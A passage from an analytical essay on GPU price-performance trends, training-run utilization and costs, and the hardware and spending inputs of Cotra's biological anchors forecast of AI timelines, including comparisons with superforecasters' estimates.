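A factor of ten in 17 years is slower than the 10 to 16 years reported in AI Impacts' 2017 *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, and Epoch AI's later, larger dataset also points to a faster rate. The narrow interval around 17 years overstates the certainty of the estimate, because AI Impacts calculated it with a bootstrap, which allows for scatter around the trend but not for faults in the source. The same card can also be the cheapest for months, so the roughly 320 ten-day minimums contain much less information than 320 independent prices would.

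AI Impacts had a second set of selling prices, from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. It contained 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018. Some were plainly wrong, such as very low 2014 prices for a card released in 2016, so AI Impacts used the set only as a check. It gave a factor of ten in about 12 years by itself, and in about 16 years when combined with the Passmark data. Launch prices gave 12.5 years. A range of 12 to 17 years describes this evidence more fairly than 16.3 to 18.1.

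Part of the difference between the launch-price and selling-price estimates comes from their start dates. When AI Impacts started the launch series in 2011, like the selling series, the estimate rose from 12.5 years to 13.5. Discounts may account for the rest. In March 2011 the cheapest card per FLOPS was the Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 and was selling for about $185. The best selling price per FLOPS was then about 26% below the best launch price. If the two series ended at the same level, a gap of that size at the start would be enough to raise the estimate from 13.5 years to 17. The slow rate might therefore reflect discounts in 2011 as much as slow progress afterwards.

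Cryptocurrency mining may also have distorted the trend. Miners bought GPUs in large numbers in 2017, and the price per FLOPS rose. AI Impacts refitted the single-precision trend using data only up to December 2016 and got a factor of ten in 16 years, so the mining boom doesn't seem to explain the slow rate. This check is a little uncertain because the calculation AI Impacts cites is labeled "2015 to 2016", while the text describes 2011 through 2016.

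The corresponding check for half precision contains an error. AI Impacts wrote that the price fell by around 14% a year from 2015 through 2016, a rate that it said would cut the price tenfold in about 8 years. At 14% a year, a tenfold fall takes about 15 years, and a tenfold fall in 8 years requires a rate of 25%. If the 8-year figure is correct, half-precision prices were already falling quickly before the boom, as AI Impacts concluded. If the 14% figure is correct, they were falling hardly any faster than single-precision prices, and most of the later gain came after 2016. Either way, the estimate covers only two years, in which the price fell by between 26% and 44%.

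The single-precision data also cover too short a period to establish the shape of the curve. The price per FLOPS fell only about 3.3-fold in nearly nine years, and a straight line fitted it about as well as an exponential. AI Impacts chose the exponential because earlier hardware prices had followed one, which is a sensible reason but not evidence from these data.

AI Impacts also acknowledged that it had effectively one source of prices and did not know how many cards each seller had at a given price or what companies pay when they buy in bulk. The Next Platform's *Tesla GPU Accelerator Bang For The Buck, Kepler To Volta* reported that Dell was taking 30 to 40 percent off its servers through its online configurator. A constant discount of 35% would raise computation per dollar by about half without changing the trend. If discounts grew over the years, retail prices would understate how fast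 computation per dollar increased, and the Passmark data cannot rule this out.

### Fused multiply-adds and Tensor Cores

A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c in a single instruction and counts as two operations. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, so training consists largely of these multiplications and additions.

Ordinary GPU cores can also do fused multiply-adds, and peak speeds assume that they do one in every cycle. The V100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia announced in 2017, has 5,120 such cores, according to Nvidia's datasheet. At about 1.53 billion cycles per second, the clock speed that the published peaks imply, its single-precision peak is:

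5,120 × 2 operations × 1.53 × 10^9 per second ≈ 15.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

The V100 was also the first Nvidia chip with Tensor Cores. These circuits do nothing except fused multiply-adds, and each one completes 64 of them per cycle in half precision. The chip has 640 Tensor Cores:

640 × 64 × 2 operations × 1.53 × 10^9 per second ≈ 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s

A developer who can use the Tensor Cores therefore gets eight times the peak speed of single-precision training on the same chip.

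AI Impacts built its fused multiply-add series by adding cards with Tensor Cores to all its half-precision data, since ordinary half-precision cores can also do this operation. The added cards account for the whole difference between the half-precision rate, a factor of ten in 10 years, and the fused multiply-add rate, a factor of ten in 4.5 years. AI Impacts judged that some of these cards improved on existing hardware by about half an order of magnitude. Over the five years of data, the 4.5-year rate amounts to 1.1 orders of magnitude. Without that improvement, the gain would be about 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten in about 8 years. The fastest of the three rates therefore depends mostly on one change in chip design, the addition of Tensor Cores.

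### Why one set of chips gives three rates

Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts that space on a chip is limited and that designers have to divide the transistors between single-precision, half-precision and fused multiply-add circuits. When a manufacturer gives more of the chip to half precision, half-precision speed rises even if the transistors are no better, and single-precision speed rises less than it otherwise could. AI Impacts suggested that half-precision prices might have fallen quickly because of this "catching up" effect rather than more fundamental progress.

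List prices for the V100 and its predecessor, the P100, show the effect. Microway's *NVIDIA Tesla V100 Price Analysis* lists the versions that fit a standard PCIe slot at $7,374 for the P100 and $10,664 for the V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Microway, which sells the chips, also compares their double-precision and deep learning speeds. Allen's *NVIDIA Unveils PCIe Tesla V100* gives the V100's half-precision speed without Tensor Cores as 28 teraFLOPS.

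| Type of arithmetic | P100, dollars per teraFLOPS | V100, dollars per teraFLOPS | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 1,569 | 1,523 | 3% |
| Half precision, ordinary cores | 394 | 381 | 4% |
| Half precision, best available circuits | 394 | 95 | 4.1-fold |

From one generation to the next, performance per dollar rose almost not at all in the older kinds of arithmetic but quadrupled in the new kind. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Formally Announces PCIe Tesla V100* described the V100 as 815 square millimetres of silicon "chock full of tensor cores". The chip also contained other circuits, so one with only Tensor Cores might have cost even less for the same speed. AI Impacts made the same point about half precision in general.

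The fused multiply-add series gives the right level for AI training. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is of the narrow kind that Tensor Cores are built to perform, and developers of large language models have since trained mainly with 16-bit numbers. Whether the series also gives the right trend depends on whether manufacturers can make the same kind of change again.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) partly in 4-bit arithmetic. If each halving of the number of bits doubles the speed, going from 16 bits to 4 gives a fourfold gain, equal to about six years of progress at the half-precision rate. Few such gains remain, because four bits can represent only 16 values and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit.

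Adding these gains as separate steps on top of the slower trend is safer than extending the fast trend for decades. A tenfold gain every five years would compound to a millionfold gain between 2020 and 2050. A tenfold gain every ten years, combined with a single fourfold gain from lower precision, would give a 4,000-fold gain. To justify the larger number, a forecaster would have to expect several more redesigns as effective as Tensor Cores, and they could not all come from lower precision.

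### A V100 bought and rented

FLOP per dollar is peak speed times utilization times seconds of service, divided by total cost. The V100 is a good test case for this calculation because large AI projects used it in the years before Cotra's draft and its prices are on record. Take the faster version, which connects to its neighbours through Nvidia's own links, with a peak of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s on the Tensor Cores. If a developer runs it without a break for three years (9.46 × 10^7 seconds) at one-third utilization, it delivers:

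125 × 10^12 × 1/3 × 9.46 × 10^7 ≈ 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* gives a price of $11,458 for one V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory in May 2018. Dividing by this price alone gives 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, but a chip cannot train anything without a server and a network. For the V100, the same study found that a complete server cost 1.69 times as much as the chips inside it, and it estimated that connecting many servers multiplies the cost by a further 1.23:

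$11,458 × 1.69 × 1.23 ≈ $23,800

A published server price supports the estimate. Wccftech reported in 2017 that Nvidia's DGX-1, a server with eight V100s, would cost $149,000. That is about $18,600 per chip before networking, compared with $19,400 in the calculation.

Electricity adds little to the total cost. The chip draws at most 300 watts, and the cost study assumes that GPUs average 75% of their maximum power and that cooling and power distribution can add 25%. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity for the chip costs about $740. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the server brings electricity to about $1,500 and the total to about $25,300 per chip, or 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Including buildings and staff would lower the FLOP per dollar somewhat.

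For a renter, compute per dollar is the FLOP delivered in an hour divided by the hourly price. At one-third utilization, a V100 delivers 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P3 Instances* lists one V100 at $3.06 an hour on demand, which gives 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. The price falls to $1.99 an hour with a one-year reservation and $1.05 with a three-year reservation.

| What the developer pays for | Dollars per hour | FLOP per dollar |
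|---|---|---|
| The chip alone, used for three years | 0.44 | 3.4 × 10^17 |
| Chip, server, network and electricity, less resale value | 0.62 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| Chip, server, network and electricity, no resale | 0.96 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Amazon rental, reserved for three years | 1.05 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| Amazon rental, reserved for one year | 1.99 | 7.5 × 10^16 |
| Amazon rental, on demand | 3.06 | 4.9 × 10^16 |

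The resale row uses the depreciation rate from the cost study, 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, at which hardware keeps about 38% of its value after three years. The owner then loses about $14,800 on the hardware. With resale, a three-year reservation costs 1.7 times as much as owning. This is close to the average gap in an earlier comparison, where *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high. Without resale, buying seems to cost nearly as much as the reservation.

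Depreciation also makes the cost depend on the age of the chips. On the same assumptions, hardware worth $23,800 loses about $6,600 of value in its first year and $3,400 in its third. Training on new chips therefore costs almost twice as much per operation, in hardware, as training on the same chips two years later.

### Problems with rental prices

*Transformative AI and Compute* recommends rental prices as a proxy because they cover running costs as well as hardware. But providers can keep them the same for years or change them suddenly.

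Amazon was already charging $24.48 an hour for eight V100s when it introduced them, according to TOP500's *Amazon Is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*, which is eight times the single-chip price of $3.06. Google introduced the V100 at $2.48 an hour, as AIwire (2018) reported that May, and Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* still lists it at $2.48 in 2026. A forecaster who followed only this listing would conclude that computing had not become cheaper in eight years. Google's price also excludes the computer that the GPU plugs into, which customers pay for separately, so it is not directly comparable with Amazon's.

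The price of Google's discounted machines, by contrast, fell quickly. Google rents out spare capacity as "preemptible" machines, which it can take back when it needs them. In May 2018 a preemptible V100 cost $1.24 an hour, half the normal price. On 11 June, Kleban (2018) announced in *Introducing improved pricing for Preemptible GPUs* that the discount would rise to 70%, and eWeek's *Google's Preemptible GPUs Provide Extra Performance at a Huge Discount* gave the new price as $0.74. The price of the same hardware had fallen by 40% in about six weeks. At AI Impacts' half-precision rate, a fall of that size would take more than two years.

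A V100 at $0.74 an hour would deliver 2.0 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, more than under a three-year reservation at Amazon, though including the cost of the host computer would narrow the gap. Google recommended these machines for short jobs that can survive interruptions. They are poorly suited to a training run that needs thousands of chips at once for months, so the lowest advertised price is not a good guide to the cost of the largest runs.

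### How much each choice matters

Renting a chip on demand yields one-seventh as many FLOP per dollar as buying it. Precision makes an even larger difference, because the V100 runs at one-eighth of its Tensor Core speed in single precision. At equal utilization, this reduces the owner's FLOP per dollar from 1.6 × 10^17 to 2.0 × 10^16. Anyone who combines a starting value from one source with a growth rate from another has to check that both use the same precision and the same kind of price.

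The starting value also cannot come from AI Impacts' cheapest cards. The best card in its launch-price series cost $0.03 per single-precision gigaFLOPS. A V100 cost $0.73 per gigaFLOPS, about 24 times as much, and $0.09 even on its Tensor Cores. Developers bought it anyway, presumably because large training runs need plenty of memory and fast connections between chips, which peak speed does not measure. The price series follow the cheapest retail hardware, but the largest training runs used much more expensive chips. Price-performance could still improve at the same pace for both, but the retail data do not show that it does.

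Length of service has a weaker effect because newer chips make old ones less valuable. Google's price list suggests that some V100s are still in use after eight years. If the owner in the example ran the chip for six years instead of three and never sold it, FLOP per dollar would rise from 1.6 × 10^17 to about 2.9 × 10^17. A fleet that is idle a fifth of the time delivers a fifth less compute.

Such differences shift a forecast's date more when affordable compute is growing slowly. If spending and price-performance together add 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, a twofold error shifts the date by nine months, and the eightfold gap between single precision and Tensor Cores shifts it by a little over two years. If spending has reached its limit and cheaper hardware adds only 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, the shifts are three years and nine years. Cotra's starting value for FLOP per dollar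 was subject to the same uncertainty.

### Utilization in recent training runs

OpenAI in 2018 and Cotra in 2020 both assumed that training runs reach about a third of peak speed. This may have been optimistic at first for the V100's Tensor Cores. AI Impacts quoted an engineer, Grigory Sapunov, who wrote in January 2020 that it was unclear how to approach the Tensor Cores' peak speed and that he knew of nobody who had achieved such a speedup on real tasks.

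Some later runs did better than a third. For BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* reports 48% on Nvidia's A100 chips. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) derives a similar figure, 49%, for Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, from Meta's published speed for a run on 2,048 A100s. Runs on the next generation of chips, the H100, had both lower and higher figures. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's model with 405 billion parameters reached 43% on 8,192 H100s, and 38% on 16,384 in a training stage that used very long texts. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) averaged 56%.

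Two figures for even newer chips are below a third. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model for generating images and videos, whose developers measured 26% on 256 Nvidia GB200s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on Nvidia B300s during steady training, and an average of 18% when the slow recovery after each restart is included.

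A third is still a reasonable middle value. Increasing the fraction from 18% to 56% raises the V100 owner's result from 0.8 × 10^17 to 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The choice of precision changes the result much more. The sample is small, though, and includes only teams that chose to publish. Developers of the most expensive recent models rarely disclose such figures.

#### What the percentages count

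Two teams can also report different utilization percentages for the same performance, depending on whether they count repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. A normal training step takes three times the arithmetic of the forward pass, and recalculating all the intermediate results raises that to four times. Counting the repeated work raises the image and video model's utilization from 26% to 33%, close to the 34% that the chips' hardware counters indicated. The lower figure is the right one for a forecast, because training compute normally means the operations the model requires. Using the higher one would make an estimate based on chip time about a quarter too high.

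The percentage of peak speed that a chip delivers also depends on which peak is used. Some chips cannot reach their advertised speed even on a single large matrix multiplication, the task that suits them best. *LLMQ* (2025) measured about three-quarters of the advertised speed on Nvidia's L40S, but 103% on the RTX 4090 and up to 108% on the RTX 5060 Ti. For the H100, *Deep Ignorance* cites an achievable maximum of 794.5 teraFLOPS, compared with 989 in the specification. Its own average of 558 teraFLOPS is 56% of the specified peak but 70% of the achievable one. Either percentage gives the correct delivered speed if the forecaster multiplies it by the corresponding peak.

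Lower precision makes it easier to mismatch utilization and peak speed. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of its 4-bit runs by the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilization can exceed 100%. That figure can be used with a 16-bit price series, but multiplying it by the much higher 4-bit peak would count the gain from lower precision twice.

#### When peak speed outruns delivered speed

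AI Impacts could use peak speeds to measure trends because utilization, if constant, cancels out of a growth rate. But utilization may fall as arithmetic gets faster, because chips also spend time waiting for data. Suppose a chip spends 60 seconds of a task on arithmetic and 20 seconds waiting for data, for a utilization of 75%. New circuits then do the arithmetic eight times as fast, in 7.5 seconds. If the waiting time stays the same, the task takes 27.5 seconds and utilization falls to 27%. Delivered speed has risen less than threefold, although peak speed has risen eightfold. Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to move, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

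The recent figures fit this pattern. The calculation for Beam uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOPS for the B300, 2.3 times that of the H100. At 21% utilization, the B300 delivered about 470 teraFLOPS, only about 9% more than the 430 that Meta's H100s had delivered two years earlier. Two teams training different models are weak evidence for a trend, and developers may learn to use the B300 better, as they did with earlier hardware.

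A continued decline in utilization would matter for long forecasts. Suppose that peak speed per dollar grows tenfold in ten years while utilization falls from 40% to 20%. Each dollar then delivers only five times as much computation, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 14 years, rather than the ten years that a price series based on peak speeds would show.

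## How the biological anchors report set its hardware and spending inputs in 2020

Cotra needed to estimate how much computation a dollar buys, how fast that amount would rise, and how spending would change over time. Part 4 of her draft explains how she chose these estimates. She also built them into a template spreadsheet, *When required computation may be affordable*, which runs from 2025 to 2100. For each year, the spreadsheet multiplies FLOP per dollar by the most that anyone would spend on a single training run. The forecast for that year is the probability that a transformative model requires no more computation than the resulting amount.

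These inputs received much less attention than the estimate of required computation. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said that she had spent relatively little time forecasting prices, spending and algorithmic progress.

| Input | Value | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 10^17 in 2020, doubled twice |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | price data and judgement about future chips |
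| Maximum FLOP per dollar by 2100 | 10^24 | judgement |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | growth in spending continued for five years |
| Doubling time of that cost after 2025 | 2 years | what companies might be able to raise by 2040 |
| Ceiling on the cost of one run | 1% of the largest economy's annual GDP | the Manhattan Project and Apollo, adjusted upwards |
| Growth of that economy | 3% a year | assumption |

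All amounts are in 2020 dollars. Only the first two inputs are closely related to the kind of data AI Impacts collected, and only the fourth resembles an extension of OpenAI's trend.

### The price of compute

The starting value is the best supported. Cotra's example of an expensive published run was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She estimated that its final training run used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, or about 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That figure is within the range that owners and renters of a V100 could get at one-third utilization.

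Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, which means it would fall tenfold every 8.3 years. That is slower than the tenfold fall every four years that AI Impacts had reported for the previous quarter of a century, but faster than the 10 to 16 years it found for GPUs in 2017. The closest of the three rates in the 2020 GPU study is the one for half precision, which is tenfold every ten years. Over 20 years, compute becomes 100 times cheaper at the half-precision rate and 256 times cheaper at Cotra's. A forecaster could therefore justify her rate by assuming the half-precision trend plus a single further gain of about 2.6 times, for example from a move to lower precision.

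It is unclear whether Cotra got her rate by averaging two of AI Impacts' estimates, and the fact that it falls between them is not evidence that she did. She lists a notebook called *Compute price trends* and a folder of data among the draft's supplementary materials, so she did analyse prices herself. Neither that list nor the description of her price forecast in *Transformative AI and Compute* credits AI Impacts.

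She also considered how chips might actually improve. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarizes an appendix in which she sketched a 144-fold gain over about 20 years, as the product of five factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, with lower precision and faster connections | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 |
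| Buyers use each chip for longer before it becomes obsolete | 2 |
| Larger production volumes, specialization and more intense optimization | 2 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years means a doubling every 2.8 years, a little slower than the 2.5 years in the spreadsheet. The two figures are close enough to support each other, but all five factors are rough guesses, and doubling the total gain would shorten the doubling time to 2.4 years.

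The first two factors are improvements in the chips themselves and multiply to 18. An 18-fold gain in 20 years is a factor of ten every 16 years, at the slow end of AI Impacts' 2017 range. The remaining eightfold gain comes from selling and using similar chips more cheaply. Cotra's rate is therefore faster than the recent GPU trend mostly because she expected chips to get cheaper after their designs stabilized. The price data of the 2010s could neither confirm nor rule this out.

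Two of these cost reductions depend on slower progress. When progress slows, makers redesign their chips less often and can charge less for each one, and a chip that stays useful for twice as long does up to twice as much work for its price. If chips keep improving quickly, these savings shrink but the first two factors grow. Errors in the factors therefore partly cancel out, so the total is more reliable than any one of them.

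Electricity limits how much cheaper chips can reduce the cost of computation. It made up about 6% of the cost of owning a V100 for three years. If hardware cost one-eighth as much per operation and electricity cost the same, electricity would be a third of the total, and the overall cost would fall less than sixfold. More efficient transistors would lower the total somewhat further by using less electricity. Cotra acknowledged that energy could eventually become the largest part of the cost.

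#### The limit on cheaper hardware

If the price of computation halved every 2.5 years until 2100, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra thought progress would level off well before that, and set a limit of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 2025 value. At that rate of halving, hardware would reach the limit in 2078.

*Transformative AI and Compute* describes the limit on further hardware progress as about six orders of magnitude, half the twelve gained in the previous 60 years. Those gains averaged one order of magnitude every five years, so Cotra expected progress to be slower than its long-run average from the start and then to slow further. The limit hardly affects forecasts for the middle of the century, but it does affect the chance that transformative AI is still unaffordable in 2100.

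Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" because they had not been the main focus of her research, and she thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. On a podcast in May 2021, she said she would be very excited to see someone work out where, when and why hardware progress would end. In August 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, said better compute projections could change his mind a lot, though he expected them to lead to similar conclusions.

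### From $1 million to $1 billion

For spending, Cotra started from AlphaStar's training cost of $1 million and allowed that companies might have done unpublished runs for $2–8 million. A published run, GPT-3, was already in that range, since its training would have cost about $3.1 million at 10^17 FLOP per dollar. OpenAI had released it in May 2020, two months before the date on the draft.

Cotra then expected the largest run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Starting from $1 million, spending would have to double every six months for five years. If a secret run had already cost $8 million, it would have to double every 8.6 months. Scott Alexander (2022) writes in his review *Biological Anchors* that Cotra got the $1 billion figure by extending a line on a graph to 2025. His account also circulates under the title *Manhattan Project*. He thought the sum was beginning to sound absurd, because OpenAI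 had started with $1 billion for the entire company.

The line cannot have been OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling from the size of AlphaStar. That trend multiplies compute about 205,000 times in five years:

10^23 FLOP × 205,000 ≈ 2 × 10^28 FLOP

At Cotra's price of compute for 2025, a training run of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost $51 billion. Her spending figure of $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, one-fiftieth as much, which implies that training compute doubles every five months.

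This slower rate fits the data available by mid-2020 much better. AlphaStar used no more compute than AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and from AlexNet to GPT-3, training compute doubled every 4.8 months on average. At that pace, compute grows by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. If cheaper hardware accounts for 0.12 of this, spending grows by the other 0.63, which would turn $1 million into about $1.4 billion after five years. Cotra's figure is therefore close to an extrapolation of the whole record since 2012, including the pause after AlphaGo Zero.

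If the 3.4-month doubling trend continued from AlphaStar, a training run would also cost 1% of US GDP by late 2025, and Carey had already shown that costs growing this fast soon exceed any budget. Cotra was forecasting for the rest of the century, so her main question was how fast spending would grow afterwards.

### Spending after 2025

Cotra calculated the two-year doubling from two spending levels, $1 billion in 2025 and low hundreds of billions in 2040, rather than from a measured trend. She judged that someone could spend the larger amount on one run by 2040, noting that the large AI companies each had about $100 billion in cash and might be able to borrow several hundred billion more if AI still looked promising. Going from $1 billion to $200 billion in 15 years takes 7.6 doublings, or about one every two years.

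The doubling time is not very sensitive to the 2040 figure. It is 2.3 years if spending on a training run reaches $100 billion that year, and 1.8 years if it reaches $300 billion. A later table that compares Cotra's inputs with other forecasts lists 2.5 years instead of two. At that rate, spending would reach $64 billion in 2040, which is short of the low hundreds of billions, so two years fits her reasoning better.

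In 2025, the doubling time for spending therefore changes abruptly from six months to two years. The data from before 2020 do not indicate when such a slowdown should happen. Cotra placed it where spending reached a sum that seemed large but possible for a company, and a date two years earlier or later would have been as easy to defend. If spending kept doubling every six months for two more years, the largest run would cost $16 billion in 2027, eight times as much as on her path.

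#### How 1% of GDP becomes the ceiling

Like Carey, Cotra based the ceiling on government megaprojects, but she used them differently. Accounts of her draft put their cost at either 0.5% or 0.75% of US GDP a year for about four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would probably be worth more, economically and strategically, than the atomic bomb or the Moon landings.

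That sum has to cover the whole project, with its researchers, experiments and failed attempts. Cotra estimated that a project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, since developers have more reason to economize on everything else when the final run is expensive. With a ratio of five:

1% of GDP × 5 years ÷ 5 = 1% of one year's GDP for the final run

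The ceiling equals the megaproject share only because the two fives cancel, and it depends heavily on the ratio of the whole project's cost to that of the final run. If the whole project cost ten times as much as the final run, the ceiling would be 0.5% of GDP, and if it cost twice as much, 2.5%. Stine found that both programs took 0.4% of GDP in their peak years. Without the upward adjustment, four years of spending at that rate would leave about 0.3% of GDP for the final run, at a ratio of five.

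The argument shows only how much a determined government might be able to spend, but the spreadsheet uses that limit as a forecast, with spending rising to the ceiling and staying there. The forecast also moves from company money to government money without any delay. A training run costs $100 billion in 2038, about as much as one large company held in cash in 2020, and more than four times that in 2042.

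### Working the calculation through

In 2025, the affordable amount of training compute is:

$10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

To find when spending meets the ceiling, we need the size of the largest economy. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at about $233 billion. With 3% growth, this becomes $262 billion in 2025. Spending has to grow 262-fold to reach the 2025 ceiling, but the ceiling keeps rising in the meantime. Spending gains 0.151 orders of magnitude a year and the ceiling gains 0.013, so the gap closes by 0.138 a year:

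log₁₀(262) ÷ 0.138 ≈ 2.42 ÷ 0.138 ≈ 17.6 years

Spending therefore reaches the ceiling in 2042. With a doubling time of 2.5 years it would do so in 2047.

| Year | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Affordable training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.6 × 10^30 |
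| 2042 (ceiling) | $441 billion | 5.2 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^31 |
| 2050 | $549 billion | 4.1 × 10^20 | 2.2 × 10^32 |

In these figures, each quantity changes at a constant rate until it reaches its limit. Cotra used logistic curves, which start at a steady exponential rate and flatten gradually, so her values would be somewhat lower near a limit.

Affordable compute grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year until 2042, with a little over half of the growth coming from higher spending. After that it grows by 0.13 orders of magnitude a year, nine-tenths of it from cheaper hardware. Alexander gives the draft's median date as 2052, ten years into the slower period. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* mentions that Cotra considered her price forecasts pretty unreliable after 2040, so growth in the slower period depends mainly on forecasts in which she had little confidence.

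Epoch AI later used cost trends to estimate when the largest training run would cost more than $233 billion in real terms. Its central estimate was 2040, the same year Cotra's spending path passes that sum, but its 90% interval ran from 2033 to 2062. The agreement on 2040 is weak evidence that anyone could predict the date well, since a 29-year interval would be consistent with many other spending paths.

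### How much the price trend matters

The next table keeps the starting point and spending path fixed and changes only the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. It gives dates for two example compute requirements, 10^31 and 10^33 FLOP. The medians of Cotra's hypotheses based on neural networks the size of the brain range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The dates leave out algorithmic progress to isolate the effect of hardware prices, so they are not forecasts of transformative AI.

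| Time for a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar | Gain from 2025 to 2050 | Affordable in 2050 (FLOP) | Year 10^31 is affordable | Year 10^33 is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (single precision) | 30-fold | 6.5 × 10^30 | 2052 | 2080 |
| 10 years (half precision) | 320-fold | 6.9 × 10^31 | 2042 | 2060 |
| 8.3 years (Cotra) | 1,000-fold | 2.2 × 10^32 | 2041 | 2054 |
| 5 years (half-precision fused multiply-add) | 100,000-fold | 2.2 × 10^34 | 2037 | 2043 |

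AI Impacts measured all the rates except Cotra's on similar hardware. The choice of rate moves the date for 10^31 FLOP by 15 years and the date for 10^33 FLOP by 37 years. The date for 10^33 FLOP is more sensitive to the rate because spending has usually reached its ceiling by then.

Cotra's choice was moderate by this standard. It gives dates close to those for half precision, especially for the smaller requirement. Arguing that she was too optimistic about hardware would mean defending something near the single-precision trend, which is a poor guide to AI training. The rapid gains from Tensor Cores would have to continue for decades for her choice to be too pessimistic.

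Changing the starting value has a smaller effect. By 2022 Cotra had raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That nearly tenfold increase brings the date for 10^31 FLOP forward by less than four years and the date for 10^33 FLOP forward by more than seven.

### How much the spending inputs matter

Changes to the spending path, by contrast, mainly affect the smaller requirement. If the largest run in 2025 cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, 10^31 FLOP would become affordable almost four years later, in 2044. The date for 10^33 FLOP would not change, because spending would still reach the ceiling by 2049 and the developer would then have as much money as before. For the same reason, if spending doubled every 2.5 years instead of every two, 10^31 FLOP would become affordable two years later, but the date for 10^33 would stay the same.

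For large compute requirements, only the height of the spending ceiling matters. Lowering it from 1% of GDP to 0.3% cuts affordable compute to about a third after 2042 and delays 10^33 FLOP by about four years. Economic growth has the smallest effect. If the economy grew by 2% a year instead of 3%, the ceiling would be about a quarter lower in 2050, which would delay 10^33 FLOP by about a year.

These modest shifts assume that spending eventually reaches the ceiling. Forecasters who doubt this get a very different result. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with the answers that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave in a 2022 tournament on long-term risks.

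| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, mid-2020s | 4 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest run, mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 or 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

If the superforecasters' figures are extended to 2050, the largest training run costs about $275 million and uses 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. Cotra's inputs give 17,000 times as much compute, because they imply about 2,000 times as much spending and 8.5 times as many FLOP per dollar.

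By 2050, the disagreement about spending is much larger than the disagreement about how long the price of compute takes to halve. Changing the halving time alone from 2.5 to 4.1 years reduces affordable compute in 2050 about 15-fold, and *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* attributes much of the difference in results to this input.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, the probability that someone can afford to train a transformative model by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%. The drop is small for a 17,000-fold reduction in compute, partly because the superforecasters also expected faster algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimates of required compute also span so many orders of magnitude that even a large change in affordable compute covers only part of the range.

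The superforecasters said prices might fall slowly because of physical limits, progress becoming harder, scarce materials, a global catastrophe, or a shift in chip design towards better memory. Cotra had discussed some of these but not scarce materials or memory. The memory argument is partly about measurement, since peak speed does not reflect better memory. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* nevertheless uses the tournament's fastest rate of decline, a halving every 2.6 years, which is almost exactly Cotra's rate. It does so partly because the superforecasters' near-term price forecasts already looked badly wrong.

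### Single values and a distribution

Cotra represented required compute as a probability distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but affordable compute in any given year is a single number because price, spending and the ceiling each have one value. The model's probability for 2050 therefore leaves out uncertainty about how much the largest training run would cost that year and how much compute a dollar would buy.

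An obvious criticism is that this makes the forecast too confident. How much too confident depends on the spread of required compute. Suppose that its standard deviation is five orders of magnitude and that affordable compute in 2050 is uncertain by 1.75, about half the gap between the fastest and slowest rows of the price table. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

√(5² + 1.75²) ≈ 5.3 orders of magnitude

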